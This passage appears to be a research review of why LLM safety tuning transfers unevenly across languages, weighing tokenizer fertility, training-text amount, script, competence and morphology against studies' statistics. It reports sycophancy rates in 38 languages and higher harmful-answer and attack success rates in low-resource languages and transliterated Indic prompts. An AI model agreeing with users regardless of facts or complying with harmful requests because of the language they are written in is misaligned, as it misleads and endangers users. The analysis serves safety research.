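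When fertility is high, a model has to put together a word's meaning from many fragments. If it does this unreliably, it may fail to recognise a request for a forged certificate. The cleanest test of this effect is to train models that differ only in their tokenizer.

Competence is how well a model understands and writes a language, which researchers measure with reading or translation tests. Low competence can raise or lower the attack success rate, as da Silva and Westphall found with eight assistants. To isolate the effect of competence, researchers can compare several models in one language, which keeps the grammar, the script and the amount of text on the web constant.

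### How the four are connected

Having little training text in a language leads to most of the other problems. A language that is rare in the tokenizer's training sample has higher fertility. A model trained on little text in a language is also worse at it, and high fertility may lower its competence further. Script can raise fertility separately, as in Khmer, where each letter takes three bytes in UTF-8. Script and the amount of text are also correlated for historical reasons, since many scripts are used for only one language, which has little text online.

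If scarce text causes leakage and also raises fertility, but high fertility does no harm itself, then fertility will correlate with leakage overall but not among languages with equal amounts of text. If scarce text instead causes leakage only by raising fertility, then languages with equal text but different fertility will still differ in leakage, while languages with equal fertility won't, however much text they have. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they measure both text and fertility well. If they sort languages into three broad tiers by amount of text, large differences in text remain within each tier, so fertility can still correlate with leakage there even if it has no effect.

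The effect of script is especially hard to separate from that of the amount of training text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) examines watermarks that hide a signal in text with look-alike or invisible characters. Across 24 scripts, scripts whose languages have more resources could carry more hidden signal (correlation 0.54). But the difference comes from how many look-alike characters Unicode, the standard list of characters, has for each script, not from training data. Resource level predicted the outcome between scripts but not within them, and most scripts contributed only one language.

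### The EU's official languages in 2024

An early regression, in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), largely avoided the problem of differing scripts because it covered the EU's 24 official languages, all of which use the Latin alphabet except Greek and Bulgarian. In each language, the researchers gave five leading models of the time 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sounded harmful, all machine-translated from English. They then estimated how a model's chance of answering depends on the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl.

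GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered significantly more harmful requests in languages with less text in Common Crawl. From English (43.8% of Common Crawl) to Maltese (0.0044%), the fitted share of harmful requests answered rises from about 4% to about 13% for GPT-4o and from about 4% to 18% for Mistral Large 2. The slopes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 were two thirds as steep as GPT-4o's, but these models answered only around 1% of harmful requests, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Llama 3.1 405B had a slight slope in the opposite direction. None of the five models refused significantly more harmless requests in languages with less text.

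Irish and Maltese have less than a tenth as much web text as Latvian, the next lowest, so they strongly influence the fit. They were also the only two of the 24 languages that neither OpenAI nor Google listed as supported, so they may have received less attention in tuning. Translation errors add to the uncertainty, since two of the 19 harmful Latvian requests that GPT-4o answered had become harmless in translation. The regression did not include tokenizer fertility or competence, so either could explain the slopes.

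### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* measures it in 38 languages and six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and machine-translated them, which gave 4,950 prompts per language and 1,128,600 tests in all.

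In each test, the model chooses between two ready-made answers. In one English example, a user praises an all-meat diet and asks whether plants aren't mostly toxic. One answer agrees, and the other says that the evidence favours a balanced diet. The model doesn't write anything. The researchers compute each answer's average log probability per token,

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $N$ its number of tokens. If the agreeing answer has the higher average, the choice counts as sycophantic.

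The languages were sorted into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones and five that are almost absent from tuning data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The table shows how often the models agreed with the user.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent | Gap between high-resource and almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
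| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

The direction is the same in all six models, which is good evidence that something goes wrong in the five languages at the bottom. It is less clear that the models lose the effect of preference tuning. A model that couldn't read Khmer and chose at random would agree with the user 50% of the time, and four of the six models are within eight points of that in the last tier. The forced choice keeps bad writing from distorting the result but doesn't help if the model fails to understand the prompt.

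Guessing can't explain all of the results, because several models agreed with the user more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in these languages. But in the published examples, the agreeing answers begin with "Yes" and repeat more of the user's wording than the disagreeing ones. A model that understands little may still assign repeated words a high probability.

The gaps were also similar across topics. Mistral's was 28.8 points on safety-critical topics such as illegal activities and 29.0 points on neutral ones such as entertainment. The study treats this as a failure to protect users where it matters most. Poor comprehension of these languages would also be expected to produce this pattern, since it would affect questions on any topic.

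### Too many categories for 38 languages

The study estimates that resource tier alone explains 32 to 72% of the variance between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raises this to between 61 and 91%, which the study presents as confirmation that structural properties of languages matter.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression has nearly as many categories as languages. The 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, 13 of which are used by only one language in the sample. A regression with a separate term for the Khmer script fits Khmer perfectly, whatever Khmer's rate is. With all the listed categories, it would fit 22 of the 38 languages exactly.

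In the table, 1 means that the regression explains all the variance. Adding family and script labels would raise the explained variance even if they had no connection with sycophancy. Tier alone uses three independent parameters and leaves 35 degrees of freedom. The full regression uses 26 parameters, 23 more than tier alone, so unrelated labels would absorb on average $23/35$, or about 66%, of the variance that tier leaves unexplained.

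| Model | Tier alone | With family and script | Expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.82 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.89 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.90 |

Only Sarvam-M's result reaches the level expected from random labels, and only barely. Merging the rare scripts into one category would lower the last column, so family and script may still matter, but the increase in explained variance is not evidence that they do.

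The tiers are also questionable. The study classes Hindi and Persian as low-resource and Indonesian and Hebrew as high-resource, although Joshi and colleagues put Hindi and Persian in a higher resource class than Indonesian and Hebrew. No language in the bottom tier uses the Latin alphabet, so an effect of the alphabet could be mistaken for an effect of scarce text. Indonesian and Malay would make a cleaner comparison because they are very similar and use the same alphabet but are in different tiers.

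Comparing models is more informative than the regression. In the low-resource tier, where 11 of the 14 languages are South Asian, Mistral 7B agreed with the user in 52.8% of tests, while Sarvam-M, whose developers specialise in Indian languages, did so in 19.5%. The grammar, scripts and prompts were the same for both models, so they can't cause the failure on their own. The difference must come from the models' size, training data, tokenizers or tuning.

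### Is the tokenizer to blame?

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* attributes differences in sycophancy between languages to the tokenizer. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility had higher rates of sycophancy. In Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, fertility and sycophancy were both low in the South Asian languages and higher in Khmer and Lao. The paper calls this "causal evidence that safety alignment is intrinsically bound to vocabulary coverage".

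The paper does not isolate the effect of tokenization, because the researchers did not change any tokenizer. Sarvam-M also has more training data in Indian languages, and the paper credits the model's good results to both the tokenizer and the data. Elsewhere, the paper names training data coverage as the decisive variable.

The study's measure of fertility, tokens per word between spaces, is also flawed. Khmer, Lao and Burmese are normally written without spaces between words, so a "word" can be a whole clause. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a study of tokenizers, treats fertility as undefined for these languages and for Thai. Three of the five languages in the most sycophantic tier therefore have very high fertility partly because they are written without spaces. Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which are in the high-resource tier, should weaken the correlation for the same reason.

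The sycophancy score can itself depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a model gives the agreeing answer a log probability of −60 and the disagreeing one −66. If the tokenizer splits each answer into 40 tokens, the average log probabilities per token are −1.50 and −1.65, and the choice counts as sycophantic. If another tokenizer splits them into 50 and 66 tokens, the averages are −1.20 and −1.00, and the choice no longer counts as sycophantic, although the total log probabilities are the same. Uneven splits like this are a particular risk in languages for which the tokenizer has few whole words. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, finds that text in these languages falls back to fragments of one or a few bytes. Determining which way this biases the sycophancy rates requires the token counts of both answers.

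One solution is to divide by something the tokenizer can't change. Bits per byte does this:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}.$$

A lower value means the model predicts the text better. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, use this measure in the controlled experiment that the sycophancy study lacks. For their main comparison, they trained one model with each of 54 tokenizers, keeping the design, training corpus and number of training tokens the same. They tested how well each model predicted translations of the same sentences in 31 languages.

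The tokenizer made a measurable difference in every language, and the difference was larger in languages with less training text (the correlation between the size of the difference and the amount of text was −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made the model worse at predicting that language in all 31 cases.

But when Meister and colleagues gave the languages with the least text the largest shares of the tokenizer's training sample, predictions got worse. Tamil received the largest share and worsened the most. Its BPB rose by 0.267, or by 0.14 when the model saw each document only once. They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the additional tokens. The sycophancy paper recommends more equitable tokenizers, but this result suggests that those may also require more text.

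The language being predicted accounted for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte (BPB), and the tokenizer accounted for almost none. But "language" includes text, script, grammar and bytes per letter, so this doesn't prove that scarce text matters more than the tokenizer. Meister and colleagues couldn't separate resource level from script either. Because they measured prediction, not refusal, the experiment doesn't show how much a tokenizer affects preference tuning.

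Most other evidence on tokenization is correlational. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 50 regressions of accuracy on fertility (tokens per word) across 16 African languages, one for each combination of ten models and five school or university subjects. Higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy in all 50. The relationship was significant in 24, and in 12 after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

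The agreement among all 50 slopes is weaker evidence than it seems, because every regression uses the same languages. If Amharic has high fertility and little text, it pulls all 50 slopes the same way. Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate fertility from the amount of training data. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests, covers a more varied set of 12 languages, including German, Korean and Tamil. It finds correlations of only −0.34 and −0.17 between fertility and the accuracy of two models, neither significantly different from zero. Chinese was among the three languages with the highest fertility for one of these models, but the model sorted 79% of Chinese requests correctly, compared with 68% of Spanish ones.

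Yoo and colleagues tested fertility and text together in 31 languages. They studied the direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separates its normal assistant behaviour from playing a character, and measured how closely each language's direction matched the English one. Both predicted the match in a joint regression, with standardised coefficients of 0.49 for text and −0.43 for fertility. Differences from English in basic vocabulary had no significant effect once the regression included text.

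This is some of the best evidence that fertility matters beyond the amount of text. But web share only approximates Qwen3's training data, whereas fertility comes from Qwen3's own tokenizer. If the text used to train that tokenizer resembled the model's training data, fertility may predict well because it reflects that data better than web share does. Yoo and colleagues also measured the strength of the assistant direction, which depended on the amount of text but not significantly on fertility.

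### Competence and the similarity of answers

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) found that competence predicts a quite different behaviour, how much a model repeats itself, while the other candidates don't. The study took 30 open-ended prompts per language, in 13 languages, from a public collection of chats, and 23 open models each answered every prompt 50 times. Another program turned each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar content have a high cosine similarity.

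The gap is the average similarity between a model's own answers to a prompt minus the average similarity between the answers of about three people. The averages were 0.857 for models and 0.657 for people, so the gap was 0.200. The larger the gap, the more uniform the model's answers are compared with people's.

The regression covered 21 of the models and compared four predictors:

- competence, from a test of translation out of English
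- resource level, from the number of Wikipedia articles
- fertility, from the number of tokens in the same translated sentences, relative to English
- morphological complexity, from the number of different word forms in those sentences

An increase of one standard deviation in competence widened the gap by 0.036 to 0.039, about a fifth of its average size, across three different embedding models. Resource level, tokenizer fertility and morphology had no significant effect with any of them.

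However, the comparison is biased toward competence, because competence has a separate value for every model in every language, while resource level and morphology have only one value per language, and the main regression includes just ten languages. The estimated effect of resource level was 0.014 to 0.023, about half that of competence, and ten languages are too few to distinguish this from zero. The estimate for tokenizer fertility was almost exactly zero, which is stronger evidence against it as a predictor, but the study included no language like Khmer or Burmese, where a tokenizer may have to work byte by byte.

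The effect of competence also disappeared when Davey and colleagues averaged across models and compared languages (a correlation of 0.06). Competence therefore helps predict which models give more uniform answers in a given language, but not which languages get more uniform answers from a typical model.

The study bears only indirectly on preference tuning, because uniform answers can be safe or unsafe and it didn't compare models before and after tuning. Tuning may make answers more uniform by favouring one style. If so, the finding would fit the idea that tuned habits appear mainly in languages a model knows well, and competence would predict how much of the tuning carries over. Testing this would require the same measurements on a model before and after English-only tuning. Until then, it is equally possible that weak models produce varied answers because they make varied mistakes. The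 effect remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language, but answers in the right language can still make little sense.

### When fertility only seems to matter

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) studied 16 languages and found that tokenizer fertility correlated at 0.455 with how much comprehension models lost outside English. Controlling for Joshi and colleagues' resource class reduced that correlation to 0.100 and the correlation for non-Latin script to 0.122. With so few languages, even the original 0.455 could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but a drop of this size is what one would expect if scarce text caused both high fertility and the loss.

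These invented numbers show how that happens. In one column, leakage depends only on the amount of text and a little noise, and in the other it depends only on fertility.

| Language | Amount of text | Fertility | Leakage if text matters | Leakage if fertility matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Much | 1.5 | 8% | 6% |
| B | Much | 2.0 | 14% | 14% |
| C | Much | 2.5 | 8% | 22% |
| D | Some | 2.5 | 32% | 22% |
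| E | Some | 3.0 | 26% | 30% |
| F | Some | 3.5 | 32% | 38% |
| G | Little | 3.5 | 48% | 38% |
| H | Little | 4.0 | 54% | 46% |
| I | Little | 4.5 | 48% | 54% |

Looking only at fertility or only at resource tiers could not distinguish the two columns. Fertility correlates strongly with leakage in both, at 0.88 in the text column and 1.00 in the fertility column. Average leakage also rises from tier to tier in both (10, 30 and 50% in one, 14, 30 and 46% in the other).

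Languages A and C have the same amount of training text, but C's fertility is higher by one token per word. If leakage depends on the amount of text, it should be 8% in both, but if it depends on fertility, it should rise from 6% in A to 22% in C. C and D allow the opposite test, because they have the same fertility but different amounts of text. Leakage in D should be four times that in C if text matters, and the same if fertility matters.

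A partial correlation does this for all nine languages at once. Let $F$ be fertility, $L$ leakage and $T$ the tier, numbered from 1 for much text to 3 for little. The correlation between fertility and leakage with the tier held fixed is

$$r_{FL \cdot T} = \frac{r_{FL} - r_{FT}\,r_{LT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FT}^2)(1-r_{LT}^2)}}.$$

In the text column, $r_{FL} = 0.88$, $r_{FT} = 0.89$ and $r_{LT} = 0.99$. The numerator of the partial correlation is $0.88 - 0.89 \times 0.99 \approx 0$, so the apparent effect of fertility disappears. In the fertility column, the partial correlation is still 1.

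A regression can separate the effects of training data and fertility only because fertility varies within each data tier. If every language with a lot of text had a fertility of 2, every language with some text 3 and every language with little text 4, the two explanations would predict the same leakage for every language.

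## Isolates and morphologically rich languages

Because models learn from text, a language's lack of known relatives can affect transfer from English only through the words it shares with other languages, its grammar, and how much of its text is online. Basque is an isolate, but it uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed from its neighbours for about two thousand years. Its word for "book", *liburu*, comes from Latin, like Spanish *libro*.

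Linguists who classify the speech of Jeju Island as a dialect of Korean consider Korean an isolate, while those who classify it as a separate language group the two in a small family called Koreanic.

Basque and Korean, the two standard examples of isolates, also differ greatly in how much text they have. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, rank Basque about 50th in Common Crawl, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. Korean has far more, and Claude Opus 4.6 was as safe in Korean as in French. Korean was one of the four languages in which English detoxification worked least well in mGPT, but the other three, Hindi, Arabic and Czech, all have many relatives. Slovak is closely related to Czech, yet it had four times as many harmful answers as Czech after the same English tuning.

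A before-and-after test of English-only tuning in Basque or Finnish would be much better evidence than these comparisons. The RefusEU experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues uses this design but does not cover Basque, Korean, Georgian, Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Tamil, Quechua or Inuktitut. Dang and colleagues' helpfulness experiment included Korean and Turkish, but only as part of an average over 22 languages. For Basque, the closest evidence comes from an effort to build a good Basque assistant.

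### Basque text and Basque instructions

Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Basque. They continued its pretraining on about 521 million words of Basque, mixed with some English. They then trained it on 518,000 machine-translated instructions and ran DPO on 61,135 preference pairs, also machine-translated from English. A native speaker graded the answers to 100 everyday instructions.

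| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Meta's chat model, then Basque DPO | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Base model, Basque instructions | 14% | 34% | 52% |
| Base model, Basque text and instructions | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| Base model, Basque text and instructions, then Basque DPO | 30% | 37% | 33% |

Meta's chat model answered 91 of the same 100 instructions correctly in English and 6 in Basque.

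The preference pairs were in Basque, so this experiment tests whether pairs in the target language can help a model that is very poor at that language, not whether English-only tuning carries over. Such a model can't easily learn which of two Basque answers is better, and the pairs apparently didn't help. They may even have made Meta's chat model slightly worse.

With 100 instructions and one grader, a change of 4 or 7 points could easily be chance. The difference between 2% and 30% is too large to attribute to chance, but those two models differ in both Basque text and Basque instruction tuning. The models in the third and fourth rows received the same instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the text. The share of correct answers rose from 14% to 23% between them, which is suggestive but could also be chance.

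Sainz and colleagues separated the effects of text and instructions more thoroughly by comparing 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each version started from the base model, a version with extra Basque pretraining, or Meta's chat model, and added a different combination of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. Meta's chat model wrote the English instructions and their answers, so they couldn't pass on knowledge from a stronger model. The table shows average accuracy on 14 Basque benchmarks for the versions that started from the chat model.

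| Added training | Accuracy in Basque |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Basque instructions | 56.8% |
| Basque text | 62.7% |
| Basque text and Basque instructions | 63.7% |
| Basque text and English instructions | 64.2% |
| Basque text and both kinds of instructions | 64.2% |

Training on Basque text made by far the largest difference. Across all the versions, it raised scores by as much as 12 points when the model had no other training in Basque. Once a model had been trained on this text, the language of the instructions hardly mattered.

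Benchmarks like these mostly use multiple-choice questions, so Sainz and colleagues also ran a public contest in which about 1,680 Basque speakers compared pairs of answers and cast 12,890 votes. They converted the votes to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies DPO. Meta's chat model scored 722. It scored 1,038 after further training on Basque text and English instructions, and 1,050 after training on Basque text and Basque instructions. The 12-point difference between the two adapted versions is well within the margin of error. The 316-point gap between Meta's model and the version trained with English instructions means, by the paper's formula, that people would prefer the adapted version's answer about 69% of the time.

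Starting from Meta's chat model also worked better than starting from the base model. With the same Basque text and both kinds of instructions, the chat-based version scored 64.2% on the benchmarks and 1,050 in the contest, compared with 61.2% and 1,025 for the base version. Meta's tuning included preference tuning, and Basque isn't among the languages that Meta officially supports for Llama 3.1. Some of what the model learned from Meta's tuning therefore seems to have carried over to an isolate, although the design doesn't separate the effect of preference pairs from that of ordinary instruction tuning.

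### Harmful answers in Basque

Sainz and colleagues checked whether Meta's safety tuning survived the adaptation. They added no safety tuning of their own. They wrote 50 prompts in Basque, some unsafe and some that only sounded unsafe, and translated them into English. Three people judged the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Basque | English |
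|---|---|---|
| 8B chat model | 8% | 4% |
| 8B chat model, with Basque text and English instructions | 24% | 16% |
| 8B base model, with the same additions | 44% | 20% |
| 70B chat model | 20% | 8% |
| 70B chat model, with the same additions | 4% | 4% |

Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 unsafe prompts, so one answer moves a rate by four points.

The second and third rows are the nearest thing here to a test of transfer. Both models received the same Basque text and English instructions, but only one had been through Meta's tuning, and it gave harmful answers to 6 Basque prompts instead of 11. Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of the safety training transfers to the new language. The direction is plausible, but five answers out of 25 could be chance. The base model may also have picked up some refusals, because Meta's chat model had written the answers it learned from.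 (A transfer ratio calculated from these rows would be 5, because the English effect in the denominator is a single answer.)

Among the small models, the original 8B chat model looks safest in Basque. Sainz and colleagues explain that it often misunderstood the prompts and gave inconsistent but harmless replies, like the weak assistants that look safe in Swahili. Better comprehension would then account for part of the rise in harmful answers from 8% to 24%, but not all of it, because harmful answers also became more common in English, which the model already understood. In the 70B model, which already knew more Basque, harmful answers became less common in both languages after the same kind of adaptation. None of the five models refused any of the safe Basque prompts, so the low rates of harmful answers don't come from refusing everything.

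Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tried to get safe answers from a Basque model without any instruction or preference tuning. They used the base version of Latxa 3.1 8B, the Basque adaptation of Llama by Sainz and colleagues. Before each request, they placed a general instruction and three worked examples, one of which showed a safe answer to a risky request. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5.

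On 200 unsafe requests, the base model with examples scored 4.39 for safety and the instruction-tuned version 4.56, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 800 general requests, the tuned version was clearly better, averaging 4.57 for quality against 3.99. So the base model could already tell many harmful Basque requests from ordinary ones, and needed only examples of how to handle them. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models often detect harm in languages where they fail to refuse.

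The same method did worse in Spanish, where Llama scored 3.69 with three examples and 4.93 after tuning. This doesn't mean that Basque is easier, because Latxa had extra training in Basque and Llama had no extra training in Spanish. But if being an isolate were a serious handicap in itself, it would be surprising for Basque to do better than Spanish, even with the extra training.

### Morphology against amount of text

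Basque is a language isolate with rich morphology, so good results in Basque suggest that neither trait is an insurmountable obstacle. Comparing languages with similar word structure but different amounts of text would help show whether morphology adds some risk.

The Slavic and Baltic languages in RefusEU include Polish, Slovenian and Latvian, whose nouns all have six or seven cases. In the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, Meta's original 8B chat model gave harmful answers to 2.25% of harmful requests in Polish, 33.65% in Slovenian and 34.55% in Latvian. The Polish rate was even slightly lower than the rate for Portuguese (3.55%), whose nouns have no cases. In the 70B model, the rates were 3.29% in Polish, 7.43% in Slovenian and 5.64% in Latvian. The grammar was the same for both models, so it can't by itself explain the large difference between them. There is also much more text in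 Polish than in Slovenian or Latvian.

These results come from finished models, but comparisons before and after tuning are consistent with them. English-only tuning reduced harmful answers by 98% in Polish and 73% in Slovenian.

The next table breaks down the results by morphology and amount of text. The left column shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harmful answer, and the right column how often Qwen2.5 14B complied with a harmful request. Because the columns use different models and measures, only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

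| | Much text | Little text |
|---|---|---|
| Many word forms | Korean: 0.28% | Bashkir: 87.9% |
| Fewer word forms | Chinese: 0.36% | Tajik: 92.0%; Yoruba: 61.5% |

Korean and Chinese are practically tied, although Korean verbs have many endings and Chinese words hardly change. Bashkir and Tajik are a better-matched pair because *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* puts them in the same resource class and tests them in the same model, and both use Cyrillic. Bashkir is agglutinative, while Tajik nouns lack Bashkir's case endings. If rich morphology added much risk, Bashkir should have done clearly worse than Tajik, but it did slightly better. Yoruba, which has very little inflection, did better than both, but it also belongs to a higher resource class.

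Belarusian, from the same experiment, makes the contrast sharper. It has six cases and also uses Cyrillic, but it has more text than Bashkir or Tajik, and Qwen complied with only 24.7% of harmful requests. A language with many word forms and a moderate amount of text therefore did far better than one with fewer word forms and little text. (Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian.)

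Khmer and Lao would fit the lower right cell better than Tajik, because their words hardly change form. Both were in the tier with the highest rates on the sycophancy test. Finnish would be a good addition to the upper left cell. Da Silva and Westphall tested it, but they had to discard many faulty Finnish translations, so some of the difficulty may come from translating the requests.

The four cells contain only one or two languages each, so they can't rule out a small effect of morphology, but they make it hard to believe that morphology has a large effect regardless of how much text a language has.

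Bashkir also shows that a language can have many relatives and still have little usable text. It is a Turkic language, related to Turkish and Kazakh and especially close to Tatar. For *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) assembled a Bashkir corpus of 46.9 million tokens. Basque is an isolate, but the Basque corpus of Sainz and colleagues has about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly 75 times as many. The comparison is rough because tokenizers differ.

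Arabov and Khaybullina also measured tokenizer fertility in Bashkir and found 2.92 to 7.80 tokens per word, depending on the model. Bashkir morphology is the same in every case, so fertility depends at least as much on the tokenizer as on the language. When they adapted three generative models to sort Bashkir texts into 19 categories, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B classified 60.6% correctly, compared with 54.7% for Mistral-7B and 50.6% for Phi-3-mini. They recommend models with a Cyrillic tokenizer and Russian pretraining. Russian isn't related to Bashkir, but the two share an alphabet and many words. The three models also differ in size and design, so the tokenizer may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

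### Dravidian and Indo-Aryan languages

South Asia allows another comparison, between strongly agglutinative Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam) and Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Bengali, which are distantly related to English. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in these four Dravidian languages and eight Indo-Aryan ones, with prompts written directly in each language.

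In the main part of the test, the models had to state in a fixed format whether they complied or refused. The attack success rate, averaged over the models, was between 0.72 and 0.84 in every language, so the averages for the two families differ by at most 0.12 and probably by less. The tasks in this part were harmless and only the wording around them was adversarial, so the rates measure resistance to pressure more than harmful output. The rates are also so high that they leave little room for differences between languages.

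When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri transliterated the same prompts into the Latin alphabet, the average rate fell from 0.755 to 0.416. That drop of 0.34 is almost three times the largest gap between any two languages, even though the grammar and vocabulary stayed the same. But a model that can't follow transliterated Tamil may fail to produce a valid answer, which the benchmark doesn't count as a successful attack, so the drop doesn't mean that Latin letters make models more careful.

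Dobler and colleagues' puzzle experiment gives some before-and-after evidence, though on reasoning rather than preferences. Training in English produced 74% of the gain from target-language training in Bengali and 61% in Telugu. The lower figure for Telugu could reflect its richer morphology or its smaller amount of text. But Bengali and Telugu were each other's best foreign training language, which common descent can't explain because they belong to unrelated families.

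### A hidden "not"

Rich morphology could still cause trouble through the tokenizer, as Lemofouet and colleagues suggest when they link fragmented tokenization to unreliable refusals. An invented Turkish example illustrates how. A user asks which medicines not to take together, and the verb is one of these two words:

- *al-malı-yım*, "take-should-I", or "I should take"
- *al-ma-malı-yım*, "take-NOT-should-I", or "I should not take"

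The two words differ only in the negative suffix *-ma-*. Suppose a tokenizer cuts the first into *alm + alı + yım* and the second into *alm + amal + ıyım*. Both begin with the same meaningless piece, and the negation is spread over two tokens, neither of which means "not". A model that missed the negation would respond as if the user wanted to combine the medicines, and might refuse a sensible safety question.

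Tokenization can hide politeness marking in a similar way. In Korean, the verb stem *ga-* ("go") takes the formal ending *-bnida*. Korean spelling groups letters into syllable blocks, so the result is *gab-ni-da*, with the first letter of the ending in the same block as the stem. A tokenizer that never splits a block can't separate the stem from the ending.

Splitting a word in the wrong places needn't cause errors, because a model processes all the tokens together and, with enough examples, can learn what *alm + amal + ıyım* means as a whole. Errors are most likely for word forms the model has rarely seen. Languages like Turkish have many such forms, and a language with little text has even more. If that is right, rich morphology does more harm when text is scarce, which would explain why Korean and Polish, which have plenty of text, do well despite their many endings.

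### Correct cuts and scrambled cuts

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how well models predict text, which supports this view. Early comparisons, including one of 21 languages by Cotterell and colleagues (2018), found that models did worse in languages with richer morphology. Later work found that the gap shrank when researchers used tokenizers that follow the boundaries between morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), or when they corrected for how much content the models had been trained on. The same number of tokens holds less content in a language whose words break into more pieces, so training on equal numbers of tokens can leave such languages with less content.

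Shani and colleagues conclude that morphology doesn't hurt performance uniformly, and that its effect depends on the tokenizer and the training data. The gaps they describe shrank but didn't always disappear. Their findings are about predicting text, so they may not apply to refusing harmful requests.

Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, tested whether tokenizers need to cut words at the correct morpheme boundaries. They used Tagalog, which puts some grammatical markers inside the root. For example, *sulat* ("write") becomes *s-um-ulat* ("wrote") and *s-in-ulat* ("was written"). Ordinary tokenizers build tokens by joining neighbouring letters, so they cannot recover *sulat* from *sumulat*.

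Antall and Saha compared three tokenizers:

- The ordinary one learned its pieces from letter frequencies alone.
- The morphological one turned *sumulat* into *sulat* plus a marker for *um*.
- The scrambled one split exactly the same words, but removed the wrong letters. It might turn *sumulat* into *sumlat* plus a marker for *u*. It always treated the same word the same way.

They adjusted the vocabularies so that all three produced about the same number of tokens per character, and trained small English–Tagalog translation models with each. The table shows the improvement over the ordinary tokenizer in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

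| Average characters per token | Morphological | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | +0.84 | not tested |
| 2.6 | +1.49 | +1.54 |
| 2.3 | +3.40 | +2.74 |

The morphological tokenizer beat the ordinary one every time, but a scrambled version that cut words at meaningless points worked about as well, so the advantage does not appear to come from grammatically correct cuts. The largest difference between correct and scrambled cuts was 0.66 points, about a third of the typical variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

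Antall and Saha suspect that the benefit comes from consistency. An ordinary tokenizer may cut two forms of a verb in unrelated ways, while the morphological and scrambled tokenizers each follow a fixed scheme. However, the scrambled tokenizer still used some grammatical information. It split only the words that the morphological one had identified as containing a marker, so the choice of words to split may matter even if the place of the cut doesn't.

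Correct cuts scored higher than scrambled ones in one other task, finding names of people, places and organisations, but only at one of the two settings. The difference was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correct cuts were not reliably better than ordinary ones in this task.

The models in this experiment had only 1.1 to 1.9 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, and their translations scored only 7 to 11 points. A large model might make use of correct boundaries that these models were too weak to exploit. The results are also not evidence about refusals. To test those, researchers would have to train two larger models that differ only in whether the tokenizer treats *-ma-* consistently, tune both on English preference pairs, and compare their refusal selectivity on Turkish requests that differ by a single "not".
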